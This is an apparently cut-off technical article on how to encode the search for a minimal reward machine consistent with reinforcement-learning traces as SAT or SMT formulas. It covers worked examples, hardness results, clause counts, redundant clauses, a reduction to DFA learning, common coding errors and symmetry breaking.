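# SAT and SMT encodings for finding minimal reward machines consistent with traces

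## Reward machines, traces and the search for the smallest consistent machine

A reward machine is a finite automaton that specifies the rewards of a reinforcement learning task. At each step it reads which events have just happened, moves to its next state, and outputs a reward. The state carries some memory of the past, so the same event can earn 1 at one time and 0 at another. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018, and at first people wrote them by hand. The inverse problem is to find a reward machine with as few states as possible that reproduces a record of the events an agent caused and the rewards it received. One way to solve it is to use a constraint solver to check whether a machine with n states can reproduce the record, and to increase n until one can.

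### Rewards that depend on history

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes a Markovian reward, which depends only on the agent's last state, the action it took there and the state it reached. In many tasks, the reward also depends on earlier events. In an example from Neider's *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines* (2023), the event D earns 1 at the end of the sequence A, B, C, D but −1 at the end of A, D. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a car that must stop for exactly one time unit at intersections when it travels on an ordinary road, and must not stop on a priority road. Whether a stop is an offence depends on which road the car came by and whether it has already stopped there.

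We can work through a much smaller example by hand. An agent has two buttons, a and b. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it presses b after pressing a, and 0 at every other step.

The formal setting is a labelled Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states with an initial state, a finite set of actions, a probability p(s, x, s′) of reaching state s′ when the agent takes action x in state s, a discount factor, and a reward function that may depend on the whole trajectory so far. It also has a finite set P of high-level events and a labelling function L, which maps each transition (s, x, s′) to its event label, the set of events true at that step. The button task has a single state and two actions, each of which leads back to that state with probability 1. With P = {a, b} there are four possible event labels, but only {a} and {b} occur, and they are written a and b from here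 on. Pressing b is the same transition every time, yet it earns 1 once and 0 otherwise, so the reward is not Markovian.

An event-label sequence is attainable if it can occur in the environment with positive probability. Every string of a's and b's is attainable in the button task, but most environments have many unattainable strings. Two reward machines that differ only on unattainable strings describe the reward equally well.

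A reward machine consists of a finite set V of states, an initial state, a transition function δ and a reward function σ. When the machine is in state v and reads event label ℓ, it moves to δ(v, ℓ) and outputs σ(v, ℓ). Automata theorists know this as a Mealy machine, here with real numbers as outputs. It differs from a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which reads a whole string and then only accepts or rejects it. This machine encodes the button task:

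| State | Meaning | On a | On b |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 (initial) | no a so far | go to v1, reward 0 | stay in v0, reward 0 |
| v1 | a has occurred, reward still to come | stay in v1, reward 0 | go to v2, reward 1 |
| v2 | reward already received | stay in v2, reward 0 | stay in v2, reward 0 |

An agent that sees only the environment's single state has to press the buttons with the same probabilities at every step. If it also tracks the machine's state, the reward becomes Markovian, and the agent can press a in v0 and b in v1.

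A trace is the record of one episode, a sequence of event labels together with the equally long sequence of rewards. A sample X is a finite set of traces. A reward machine is consistent with X if it outputs exactly the recorded rewards on every trace in X, and minimal if no consistent machine has fewer states. The sample for the button task has three traces:

- b, with reward 0
- abb, with rewards 0, 1, 0
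- abab, with rewards 0, 1, 0, 0

### Solving the example by hand

One state is not enough, because a one-state machine always gives b the same reward. In the traces, the reward for b is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

Two states are not enough. The first trace fixes σ(v0, b) = 0. In abb, the b at the second step earns 1, so reading a must take the machine from v0 to the other state, v1, with σ(v1, b) = 1. The third step is another b but earns 0, so the machine must be back in v0 after ab. In abab, the third letter, a, then leads to v1 again, and the fourth letter, b, earns 1 where the trace records 0.

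The argument also shows that the machine can be in neither v0 nor v1 after ab, so it needs a third state, v2. The machine in the table has these states and reproduces all three traces, so the minimum is three.

A machine is minimal only for a given sample of traces. Without the trace abab, two states would be enough here, but the two-state machine would encode a different rule, rewarding the first b after every new a.

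### Why look for the smallest machine

A machine that is merely consistent with the sample is easy to build. The sample's prefix tree has one node for each distinct beginning of a trace, including the empty one, and each edge is labelled with the recorded reward. For X the tree has six edges and seven nodes: the empty string, a, b, ab, aba, abb and abab. As a seven-state machine, the tree reproduces X but predicts nothing else. For example, it cannot predict the rewards for aab, because no trace in X begins with aa. The three-state machine outputs 0, 0, 1, which happens to be right.

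The sample X leaves four of the machine's six transitions free, meaning it does not fully determine them. It contains no a pressed in v1, so both the target and the reward of that transition are open. It fixes the reward but not the target for b in v0 and b in v2, and a pressed in v2 may lead to v0 or to v2. If a solver picks v0 as the target of a in v2, the resulting three-state machine fits X, but on abaab it outputs a second reward of 1 at the last step, where the true reward is 0. If the agent ever presses that sequence, the trace is a counterexample, and adding it to the sample rules this machine out.

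Minimality forces the machine to reuse states, and each reuse is a guess that two histories have the same future, so the smallest consistent machine is not guaranteed to be the right one. Xu and colleagues describe the preference for few states as an Occam's razor strategy. Learning theory offers some support for it. In *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, Pitt and Warmuth point out that DFAs would be learnable from random examples, in the "probably approximately correct" sense, if an efficient algorithm could always find a consistent DFA at most polynomially larger than the smallest one. The existence of such an algorithm is only a sufficient condition, and the result concerns examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which an exploring agent does not supply.

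Minimality also has more practical benefits. A person can give each of three states a meaning, as in the table, and notice when one makes no sense. Having few states also reduces learning effort, because q-learning for reward machines, the standard algorithm for exploiting a known machine, keeps a separate table of action values for every machine state. Finally, the proof that an agent can learn the machine and an optimal policy together relies on minimality because a minimal hypothesis never has more states than the true machine.

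All this assumes that the agent can see its environment's state and lacks only the memory behind the reward. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, by Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, gives a case where the smallest machine is nearly useless. Pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, the agent sees only the room it is in, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. A single-state machine that outputs 1 on the event "ate a cookie" and 0 otherwise reproduces every reward. But the agent needs to remember where the cookie might be, which takes a bigger machine, such as the paper's four-state one. Minimizing the number of states is therefore the right target for explaining rewards, but it can be the wrong one when the agent uses the machine to choose actions.

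### How hard the search is

The decision version of the problem is to determine, given a sample X and a number k, whether a consistent machine with at most k states exists. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, because replaying the traces and comparing the rewards is enough to check a machine. It is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP).

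The usual citation for this is a 1978 paper by E. Mark Gold, and Xu and colleagues call the reward-machine case a direct consequence of Gold's result for regular languages, the languages that DFAs recognise. However, Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) point out in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* that Gold worked with Mealy machines rather than DFAs. They give counterexamples to two published adaptations for DFAs over two letters and supply a correct proof. Gold's Mealy machines are closer to reward machines than DFAs are, but his data contain only the last output for each input string, whereas a trace records a reward at every step, and this extra information could make the problem easier.

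Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, prove that the problem is NP-complete for Mealy machines with two input letters and two possible outputs, even when every output is recorded. It remains NP-complete when the sample is a single trace.

An earlier construction by Chenyi Zhang, which Dumitru and colleagues review for DFAs, shows why the problem is hard, and it carries over to reward machines with small changes. The reward machine version starts from any graph and has one event for each vertex and one for each edge. For each edge e between vertices u and w, the sample contains the trace u, e with rewards 0, 1 and the trace w, e with rewards 0, 0. Since e earns different rewards after u and after w, the machine must be in different states after those two events. If each vertex is coloured by the state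 its event leads to, neighbouring vertices get different colours. Conversely, a colouring with K colours gives a consistent machine with one state per colour, any of which can be the initial state. A consistent machine with at most K states therefore exists exactly when the graph can be coloured with K colours, and graph colouring is a classic NP-complete problem.

Finding a machine close to the smallest size is also hard in general. Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent DFA with fewer than opt^c states for any constant c, where opt is the number of states in the smallest one. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, strengthened this to a factor of n^(1−ε) for a sample of size n, for any ε > 0. The prefix tree, which just stores the sample, already achieves a factor of order n,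 so an efficient algorithm can guarantee almost no improvement on it in the worst case. Dumitru and colleagues also rule out polynomial approximation factors for Mealy machines with all outputs recorded, but only for samples of several traces. The question is open for a single trace.

These theorems concern how the problem's difficulty grows, so they are less discouraging than they sound for someone who expects a machine with four or five states. If the number of states k and the number of event labels m are both fixed, there are k^(km) transition functions to try, and replaying the traces on each one shows whether any transition would need two different rewards. With two event labels, there are 16 candidates for two states and 729 for three. Each check takes time proportional to the size of the sample, so the whole search is polynomial for fixed k and m. It soon becomes impractical, though,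 since ten states and two event labels already give 10^20 candidates. The approximation result also concerns large optima, because Pitt and Warmuth's definition requires an approximation algorithm to perform well only when opt exceeds some constant.

However, the problem remains hard even for machines with few states if the number of event labels can grow. Deciding whether a graph can be coloured with three colours is NP-complete, so by the construction above, deciding whether a consistent three-state reward machine exists is also NP-complete. For DFAs, Pitt and Warmuth report a result of Dana Angluin's that even the two-state question is NP-hard. This matters when a designer adds events to P, because each new event doubles the number of possible event labels.

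The difficulty also depends on which strings the sample contains. Pitt and Warmuth recall that Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin found a polynomial-time algorithm for DFAs when the sample contains every string up to a given length, and that Angluin showed the problem to be NP-hard again when even a small fraction of those strings is missing. An agent's traces almost never cover every string, but they also don't usually resemble the samples in the hardness proofs, which are deliberately built to encode graphs or logical formulas. Finding out whether a particular task's traces are hard for a particular solver requires running the solver on them.

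### From automata to solvers

A propositional formula combines true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". Solvers usually take it as a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. For example, the clauses (x or y) and (not x or y) both hold only if y is true, so adding the clause (not y) leaves no satisfying assignment.

A SAT solver is a program that finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. Modern solvers often succeed on formulas far too large to check one assignment at a time, though they can still take exponential time. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver also accepts statements about numbers, functions and other mathematical objects. Given σ(v0, b) = 0, σ(v, b) = 1 and v = v0, it detects the contradiction without extra constraints, because a function has only one value for each input.

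Because deciding whether a consistent machine with k states exists is in NP, the problem can be translated into a propositional formula of polynomial size. Marijn Heule and Sicco Verwer published a compact translation for DFAs in 2010. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016) summarise the method in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*. It builds the prefix tree of the accepted and rejected strings, and the solver assigns each node a colour that stands for a state of the DFA. If the formula has no solution, the program adds a colour and tries again. An adapted version won the StaMInA competition in automaton learning. From 2012 Daniel Neider developed related SAT and SMT methods for program verification, where the task is to find a small automaton that separates two sets of strings.

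Xu, Neider and colleagues applied the idea to reward machines in a 2019 preprint that appeared at the planning conference ICAPS in 2020. A DFA sample labels each whole string as accepted or rejected, but a trace has a reward for every step, so the outputs belong on the machine's transitions. The outer procedure is the same. It builds one formula for each k, starting at k = 1, that is satisfiable exactly when a consistent machine with k states exists. Any solution contains enough information to construct such a machine. For the sample X, the formulas for k = 1 and k = 2 would be unsatisfiable, and a solution for k = 3 would give a machine.

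For the preprint's experiments, Xu and colleagues inferred machines with a polynomial-time heuristic instead of this procedure, because they judged that the SAT approach "still does not scale to large problems". The heuristic starts from the prefix tree and merges states as long as the result stays consistent. It does not guarantee a minimal machine, so the convergence guarantee no longer holds, although they report that in practice the policies usually still reached the optimum.

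## Writing trace consistency as a Boolean formula

*Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) uses only Boolean variables in its formula for a reward machine with n states. Its algorithm, AdvisoRL, adds constraints for a user's advice. Without advice, the formula expresses only consistency with the traces.

### Building the prefix tree

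The program first builds the sample's prefix tree. It creates a root for the empty string, written ε, and reads each trace from there one step at a time. If the current node already has a child for the next event label, the program moves to that child. Otherwise it creates the child and writes the recorded reward on the new edge. For the button task's sample X, this produces six edges:

| From | Event label | To | Reward |
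|---|---|---|---|
| ε | a | a | 0 |
| ε | b | b | 0 |
| a | b | ab | 1 |
| ab | a | aba | 0 |
| ab | b | abb | 0 |
| aba | b | abab | 0 |

When the program moves along an existing edge, it must compare the reward in the trace with the reward on the edge. If they differ, no reward machine of any size fits the sample, because a deterministic machine always outputs the same rewards for the same sequence of event labels. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, call such traces prefix-inconsistent. In their example, an agent fetches equipment, finds platinum and takes it to a market where prices fluctuate, so the same seven event labels can end with a reward of 0.95 in one episode and 1 in another.

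Even without noise in the rewards, two traces can conflict if the events are too coarse. Suppose the designer of the button task had recorded both buttons as a single event, "press". The sequences ab and bb would then look the same, but the first earns 0, 1 and the second earns 0, 0. In either case the program should stop and print the two traces, because the formula is unsatisfiable for every n and a loop that raises n until it finds a solution would never end.

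While it builds the tree, the program also collects the event labels and reward values in the sample. For X, the labels are a and b, and the rewards are 0 and 1. The empty set of events also counts as a label, and in many environments it is the most common one. In the platinum example, four of the seven steps have it. Neider and colleagues write their formulas over all possible event labels, 128 in their office environment, which has seven events. The program can leave out labels that don't occur in the sample, because the sample doesn't constrain transitions on them and they can't affect whether a consistent machine exists. Someone must still decide what the finished machine should do when the agent meets a new label.

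### The variables

The encoding uses three kinds of variables, where p and q stand for states, ℓ for an event label, r for a reward and λ for a prefix:

- d(p, ℓ, q) is true if the machine moves from p to q on reading ℓ.
- o(p, ℓ, r) is true if the machine outputs r on reading ℓ in p.
- x(λ, q) is true if the machine is in q after reading λ.

The d and o variables describe the machine, and the x variables record its path through the sample. With m event labels, R reward values and N prefixes, there are mn² variables of type d, mnR of type o and Nn of type x. The button sample has m = 2, R = 2 and N = 7, which gives a total of 2n² + 4n + 7n variables. That is 13 variables for one state, 30 for two and 51 for three.

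### The clauses

In the formulas below, ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". An implication such as A ∧ B → C becomes the clause ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C. The states are v0 to vn−1, and v0 is the initial state.

| Constraint | Formula | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state: before any event, the machine is in v0 and nowhere else | x(ε, v0) ∧ ¬x(ε, q) for every q other than v0 | n clauses with a single variable each |
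| Exactly one target for each state p and event label ℓ | exactly one of d(p, ℓ, v0), …, d(p, ℓ, vn−1) is true | d(p, ℓ, v0) ∨ … ∨ d(p, ℓ, vn−1), and ¬d(p, ℓ, q) ∨ ¬d(p, ℓ, q′) for each pair of states |
| Exactly one reward for each state p and event label ℓ | exactly one of the variables o(p, ℓ, r) is true | one long "or" over all r, and ¬o(p, ℓ, r) ∨ ¬o(p, ℓ, r′) for each pair of rewards |
| Run propagation, for each edge from λ to λℓ and all p and q | x(λ, p) ∧ d(p, ℓ, q) → x(λℓ, q) | ¬x(λ, p) ∨ ¬d(p, ℓ, q) ∨ x(λℓ, q) |
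| Reward agreement, for each edge from λ to λℓ with reward r and all p | x(λ, p) → o(p, ℓ, r) | ¬x(λ, p) ∨ o(p, ℓ, r) |

Only the last two constraints depend on the traces. For example, with two states, the edge from a to ab adds four propagation clauses, one for each choice of p and q, and two reward clauses, ¬x(a, v0) ∨ o(v0, b, 1) and ¬x(a, v1) ∨ o(v1, b, 1).

A program can count the clauses family by family and compare the result with the expected number. For X the counts are:

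| Constraint | General number | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | n | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Exactly one target | mn(1 + n(n−1)/2) | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| Exactly one reward | mn(1 + R(R−1)/2) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Run propagation | (N−1)n² | 6 | 24 | 54 |
| Reward agreement | (N−1)n | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | | 19 | 54 | 111 |

### What the solver does with the button sample

Most of a SAT solver's work is unit propagation. When all but one of the literals in a clause are false and the last is unassigned, the solver makes that literal true to satisfy the clause. It guesses a value only when there are no such clauses.

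With only one state (n = 1), the solver doesn't need to guess. Each "at least one target" clause contains one variable, so both transitions lead back to v0 and propagation places all seven prefixes there. The edge from ε to b then requires o(v0, b, 0) and the edge from a to ab requires o(v0, b, 1), but these can't both be true.

With two states, unit propagation is again enough:

1. Since x(ε, v0) is true, the edge from ε to b makes o(v0, b, 0) true and therefore o(v0, b, 1) false.
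2. The edge from a to ab has reward 1, so x(a, v0) would require o(v0, b, 1). This makes x(a, v0) false and rules out d(v0, a, v0). The only target left is v1, so d(v0, a, v1) and x(a, v1) are true.
3. The same edge now makes o(v1, b, 1) true and o(v1, b, 0) false. Because the edge from ab to abb has reward 0, x(ab, v1) is false. The b-transition from v1 must go to v0, and x(ab, v0) is true.
4. From v0, a leads to v1, so x(aba, v1) is true. The last b in abab earns 0, which requires o(v1, b, 0), and that is already false.

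This is the argument by hand from before, broken into clauses.

For n = 3 the solver has to guess, starting with whether a leads from v0 to v1 or to v2. These two options differ only in the names of the states, and further constraints on the numbering can keep the solver from wasting effort on both. In the solution for the button task's three-state machine, 19 of the 51 variables are true: six transitions, six rewards and seven positions (v0 for ε and b, v1 for a, and v2 for ab, aba, abb and abab).

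### Why the formula is correct

Neider and colleagues state as a theorem that every solution gives a consistent machine and every consistent machine gives a solution. The short proof also shows which clauses matter.

Any solution of the formula defines a reward machine that outputs the recorded reward at every step of every trace. For each state p and event label ℓ, exactly one d(p, ℓ, q) and exactly one o(p, ℓ, r) are true, so we can set δ(p, ℓ) = q and σ(p, ℓ) = r. If this machine reaches state p after a prefix λ, then x(λ, p) is true, by induction on the length of λ. For the empty prefix, the initial-state clause makes x(ε, v0) true. If the claim holds for λ and the tree has an edge from λ to λℓ, then x(λ, p) and d(p, ℓ, δ(p, ℓ)) are both true, so propagation makes x(λℓ, δ(p, ℓ)) true, and δ(p, ℓ) is the state the machine reaches next. If that edge has reward r, reward agreement makes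 o(p, ℓ, r) true, so σ(p, ℓ) = r.

For the other direction, take a consistent machine with n states and name its initial state v0. Any reward it outputs that never occurs in the sample can appear only on free transitions, so replacing it with a value from the sample keeps the machine consistent. Set each d and o variable according to the machine, and set x(λ, q) to true only for the state q that the machine reaches after λ. The first three constraints hold because the machine has one initial state, and one target and one reward for each state and event label. Propagation holds because x follows the machine's actual path, and reward agreement holds because the machine is consistent.

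A consistent machine with fewer than n states also yields a solution, since adding states that no trace reaches brings the total to n. So if the formula is satisfiable for some n, it is satisfiable for every larger n.

### Why x needs no "at most one state" clause

The formula allows a solver to set both x(ab, v0) and x(ab, v2) to true, although a machine can't be in two states at once. This does no harm because the proof uses only the x variable for the state that the machine reaches, and the clauses guarantee that this variable is true. A surplus true x variable can only add requirements, because on the left of an implication it forces further positions and rewards. Setting all the surplus x variables in a solution to false gives another solution.

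The same reasoning shows that three groups of clauses are unnecessary. The clauses ¬x(ε, q) for the other states can be dropped because x(ε, v0) alone starts the induction. The "at most one target" clauses can be dropped because, if the solver sets two targets for the same state and event label, propagation makes both continuations match the traces, and the program can pick either. The "at least one reward" clauses only give values to free transitions, since reward agreement already sets the others. Without these three groups, the formula for n = 3 has 85 clauses instead of 111.

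A related encoding deliberately allows this kind of overlap. The appendix of *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines* (2021) uses clauses to encode the task of replacing a given Mealy machine with a smaller one. The solver groups the old machine's states into classes that become the states of the new machine. An old state can belong to several classes, and for each class and input, a clause requires at least one successor class.

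Prefixes at the ends of branches need no x variables. Nothing follows b, abb or abab in the sample, so their x variables appear only on the right of propagation clauses. Setting them all to true satisfies those clauses. Dropping them removes another 27 clauses and 9 variables for n = 3. This fails if the encoding includes "at most one state" clauses for x.

The other constraints are all necessary. In particular, only the "at most one reward" clauses can produce a contradiction between two traces. Leaving out the unnecessary clauses may not help, however, because they can speed up the search.

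### How the formula grows

Adding up the general numbers gives mn² + mRn + Nn variables and

n + mn(1 + n(n−1)/2) + mn(1 + R(R−1)/2) + (N−1)(n² + n)

clauses. For realistic samples, the term (N−1)n² from run propagation is usually the largest, so the number of clauses grows in proportion to the number of prefixes and to the square of the number of states. Doubling the amount of distinct trace material doubles the formula, and doubling the number of states quadruples it.

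Two other terms can dominate the formula's size. There are about mn³/2 "at most one target" clauses, which exceeds the propagation term once mn, the number of transitions in the machine, is more than about twice N. A sample that small leaves most transitions unconstrained anyway. The number of "at most one reward" clauses grows with the square of the number of reward values. With 20 transitions and 100 different rewards, there are 99,000 of them, which is one reason to treat real-valued rewards differently.

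Large formulas usually come from long episodes. Xu and colleagues let episodes in their office environment run for 1,000 steps. A hundred such traces with little in common produce a tree of nearly 100,000 edges, which gives about 2.5 million propagation clauses for n = 5. The formula for a given n is easy to generate in one pass over the tree, so the constraints are memory and solving time. However, formula size poorly predicts solving time, since unit propagation can solve a large formula quickly and a small one can require a long search.

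### Heule and Verwer's colouring of the prefix tree

In Heule and Verwer's compact DFA encoding, the solver colours the nodes of the prefix tree. Only nodes where a sample string ends are marked accept or reject. Accepted and rejected nodes can't share a colour, and if two nodes share a colour, their children for the same input symbol must also share a colour.

Written out directly, the rule about children needs clauses for every pair of nodes with the same incoming symbol. Heule and Verwer (2013) report in *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers* that this takes on the order of n²N² clauses. They instead add a variable for each possible transition, the same as d(p, ℓ, q) above. Each edge of the tree then has to agree with a transition rather than with every other edge, which reduces the number of clauses to the order of n²N. For a tree of 1,000 nodes, this makes the formula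 roughly a thousand times smaller.

Ulyantsev and colleagues list nine types of clauses. In the table, z(q) is true if state q accepts, ℓ is an input symbol of the DFA, and the other variables mean the same as before.

| Type | Clause | Meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬x(λ, q) ∨ z(q), for accepted λ | the state of an accepted string accepts | required |
| 2 | ¬x(λ, q) ∨ ¬z(q), for rejected λ | the state of a rejected string rejects | required |
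| 3 | x(λ, v0) ∨ … ∨ x(λ, vn−1) | every node has at least one colour | required |
| 4 | ¬x(λ, p) ∨ ¬x(λℓ, q) ∨ d(p, ℓ, q) | the colours of a node and its child determine a transition | required |
| 5 | ¬d(p, ℓ, q) ∨ ¬d(p, ℓ, q′) | a transition has at most one target | required |
| 6 | ¬x(λ, q) ∨ ¬x(λ, q′) | every node has at most one colour | redundant |
| 7 | d(p, ℓ, v0) ∨ … ∨ d(p, ℓ, vn−1) | a transition has at least one target | redundant |
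| 8 | ¬x(λ, p) ∨ ¬d(p, ℓ, q) ∨ x(λℓ, q) | a node's colour and a transition determine the child's colour | redundant |
| 9 | ¬x(λ, q) ∨ ¬x(μ, q), for conflicting nodes λ and μ | nodes that can't merge have different colours | redundant |

Type 8 is identical to run propagation, and type 7 to the "at least one target" clauses. Both are redundant for Heule and Verwer but necessary for Neider and colleagues, because the two encodings work in opposite directions. In Heule and Verwer's required clauses, the node colours determine the transitions, while in the reward-machine encoding the transitions determine where each prefix ends up. Either group of clauses is complete without the other, but mixing half of one with half of the other gives a formula that is too weak. With types 4 and 7 alone, for instance, no node would need a colour.

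The colouring encoding needs few changes to work for reward machines. *Grammatical Inference as a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Problem* (Smetsers, 2017) uses the same kind of prefix tree for DFAs and Mealy machines and changes only the constraint on outputs. For reward machines, we replace z(q) and clause types 1 and 2 with the o variables, the reward agreement clauses and the "at most one reward" clauses. For X and n = 3, the required part of the colouring version has 103 clauses.

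#### Why add clauses that change nothing?

A redundant clause never removes a correct solution, so it affects only the search, where it can save steps. For example, suppose a solver has ten states to choose from and has set a node's colour and the transition for the next symbol. A type 8 clause then gives the child's colour in one step. With only the required clauses, the solver can reach the same result by excluding the nine other targets (type 5), then the nine other colours for the child (type 4), and then taking the only colour left (type 3).

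Type 9 clauses save the solver more work. In the button sample, ε and ab cannot share a state, even though b earns the same reward after both. If they did, a and aba would also have to share a state, but b earns 1 after a and 0 after aba. A program can find this conflict once, when it builds the tree, and add ¬x(ε, q) ∨ ¬x(ab, q) for every state q. Without these clauses, the solver may rediscover the conflict separately for each state.

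Heule and Verwer's earlier paper, *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, tested the encoding on DFA problems with 16 to 21 states. Adding types 6, 7 and 9 made the formulas about four times larger, but the larger formulas did best on the hardest problems, ahead of both the smaller formulas and two search methods based on merging states. The merging methods were faster on average.

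Heule and Verwer later left out type 9 for the StaMinA competition, whose automata had about 50 states, because it can add on the order of nN² clauses and only increased the solving time. They kept types 6 and 7, which are "blocked clauses". Unsatisfiability can always be proved without blocked clauses, and removing them speeds up the solver on some other problems, but Heule and Verwer had found that keeping them helped with DFAs. All these timings come from old solvers and DFA samples, so for reward machines it is sensible to make each group of redundant clauses optional and time the solver on traces from the actual task.

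Even the compact encoding was too large to apply directly to the competition data. Heule and Verwer report that it quickly required hundreds of millions of clauses. They therefore merged nodes with a greedy heuristic first and gave the solver only the remaining problem, so their final DFAs were no longer guaranteed to be minimal.

### Treating a reward machine as a DFA

Someone who already has a good DFA learner may prefer to reuse it instead of writing a new encoding, since a reward machine can be described by a DFA that reads pairs of an event label and a reward. The DFA accepts a string of pairs if the machine outputs exactly those rewards on those event labels. For the button task, it accepts (a, 0)(b, 1) and rejects (a, 0)(b, 0).

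The traces supply only accepted strings, and these aren't enough. A DFA with a single accepting state accepts every string and therefore fits them all. The program has to add rejected strings, which it can do because the machine is deterministic: if b earned 1 after a, it can't also earn 0 there. For each edge of the prefix tree, it takes the string of pairs up to that edge and replaces the last reward by each other value in the sample. This gives (N−1)(R−1) rejected strings, or six for X:

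- (a, 1)
- (b, 1)
- (a, 0)(b, 0)
- (a, 0)(b, 1)(a, 1)
- (a, 0)(b, 1)(b, 1)
- (a, 0)(b, 1)(a, 0)(b, 1)

The program must also mark every prefix of a trace as accepted, including the empty one. Marking only the complete traces is an easy mistake, and the result looks plausible. For X, a three-state DFA then fits all the strings, because it can also use the state after (a, 0) as its rejecting state. When all prefixes are marked, the DFA needs four states.

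In general, when the sample contains at least two reward values, the smallest DFA has exactly one more state than the smallest reward machine. Any reward machine can be turned into a DFA by making all its states accepting and adding a single rejecting state for wrong rewards, which the DFA never leaves. Conversely, a DFA that fits the sample needs at least one rejecting state, and no trace passes through a rejecting state because every prefix of a trace is accepted. The accepting states therefore form a reward machine on their own. For each state and event label that a trace uses, only one reward leads to an accepting state, since strings with any other reward must be rejected. Transitions that no trace uses are unconstrained, and the program has to fill them in.

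This reduction produces more clauses than the direct encoding. The prefix tree for X grows from 6 edges to 12, because each edge now has a rejected sibling, and the DFA needs four states where the reward machine has three. Heule and Verwer's type 4 clauses alone number 12 × 16 = 192, compared with 54 propagation clauses in the direct encoding. The tree grows by a factor of R, so the difference is larger with many reward values. The reduction makes sense when the rewards are 0 and 1 and a well-tested DFA program is available. Otherwise the direct encoding is the better choice, because it is smaller and not much harder to write.

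### Typical coding errors

Mistakes in an encoding rarely cause a crash. The solver correctly solves the wrong formula, and the result is a machine that is too small, too large or subtly wrong. The button sample is small enough to expose many of them:

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| x(ε, v0) is missing | n = 1 is satisfiable, because every x variable can be false |
| "At least one target" clauses are missing | n = 1 is satisfiable with no transitions |
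| "At most one reward" clauses are missing | n = 1 is satisfiable, with both rewards set for b |
| Reward agreement uses the state after the step instead of the state before it | n = 3 is satisfiable, but the machine outputs 1 for the last b of abb |
| Each trace gets its own copy of the x variables | the answers are right, but n = 3 has 63 variables instead of 51 |

Other errors show only on other samples. If the program stores event labels as ordered lists, {a, b} and {b, a} count as different labels. Traces that should contradict each other may then appear consistent, and the machine comes out too small. Rounding errors in decimal rewards can instead create false contradictions. If 0.3 and 0.1 + 0.2 count as different values, two identical episodes can appear prefix-inconsistent. Printing the collected event labels and rewards before solving reveals both problems. If the program silently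 overwrites the reward on an existing edge when a prefix repeats, it loses the evidence of inconsistency, and the machine fails on the earlier trace. Numbering the variables from 0 also causes errors, because the standard file format for SAT solvers uses 0 to mark the end of a clause.

Replaying every trace on the finished machine is the most useful routine check. It takes a few lines of code and catches any error that lets an inconsistent machine through, but it can't catch an error that rules out correct machines. One sign of the latter is a loop that reaches too large an n. For a prefix-consistent sample, a machine with one state for each prefix that has a continuation is always consistent, because the remaining prefixes can lead to any state. X has four prefixes with continuations (ε, a, ab and aba), so an unsatisfiable formula at n = 4 means the encoding is wrong.

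Some over-strict formulas pass even this test. The colouring encoding should require only that nodes in the same state have children in the same state. In Heule and Verwer's earlier paper, the description of the direct encoding also requires the converse, that children in the same state have parents in the same state. The later paper has the correct rule. With the converse added, the button task's own machine is no longer a solution, because ab and abb both end in v2 while their parents a and ab are in v1 and v2. The solver still finds a three-state machine for X, and that machine passes replay. But every three-state machine that satisfies the stricter formula leaves v2 when it reads b, and can then give a second reward that the real task never gives.

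To catch this, the programmer can add clauses that fix the machine to one known to be correct. For X and n = 3, twelve clauses fix the six transitions and six rewards of the button machine. If the formula is then unsatisfiable, some clause forbids a machine that it should allow, and the programmer can find the constraint family responsible by removing the families one at a time.

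## Removing renamed copies of the same machine

The formula fixes only the initial state's name. If we exchange v1 and v2 throughout the button task's machine, different variables become true but the machine outputs the same rewards on every trace, so the formula has two separate solutions that describe the same machine.

A machine with n states, all reachable from v0, has (n−1)! such numberings, which is 2 for three states, 24 for five and 362,880 for ten. They are all different, because some sequence of event labels leads from v0 to each state, so a renaming that changes no transition must leave every state's number the same. Heule and Verwer count k! for k colours, since their clauses also leave the colour of the root open.

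Renamed copies do little harm when the formula has a solution, because the solver can stop at any of them. They matter when it has to prove that n states are too few. After a contradiction, a SAT solver adds a clause that rules out the guesses responsible, but only for the particular states involved. If the clause rules out a certain loop between v1 and v3, the solver may still have to refute the same loop between v2 and v4. In the worst case, it repeats the whole argument for every numbering of the states. The search for a minimal machine usually includes at least one such proof, for the largest n that is too small.

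### Fixing the states of a clique

Two prefixes are incompatible if some common continuation earned different rewards after them. No consistent machine can be in the same state after both. The button sample has four incompatible pairs:

| Prefixes | Common continuation | Reward for its last event |
|---|---|---|
| ε and a | b | 0 and 1 |
| a and ab | b | 1 and 0 |
| a and aba | b | 1 and 0 |
| ε and ab | ab | 1 and 0 |

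The incompatibility graph has a node for each prefix and an edge for each of these pairs. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two are joined by an edge, and here ε, a and ab form a clique of size 3. Every consistent machine puts them in three different states, so the program can decide in advance to call those states v0, v1 and v2. (The size of the clique is also a lower bound on n.)

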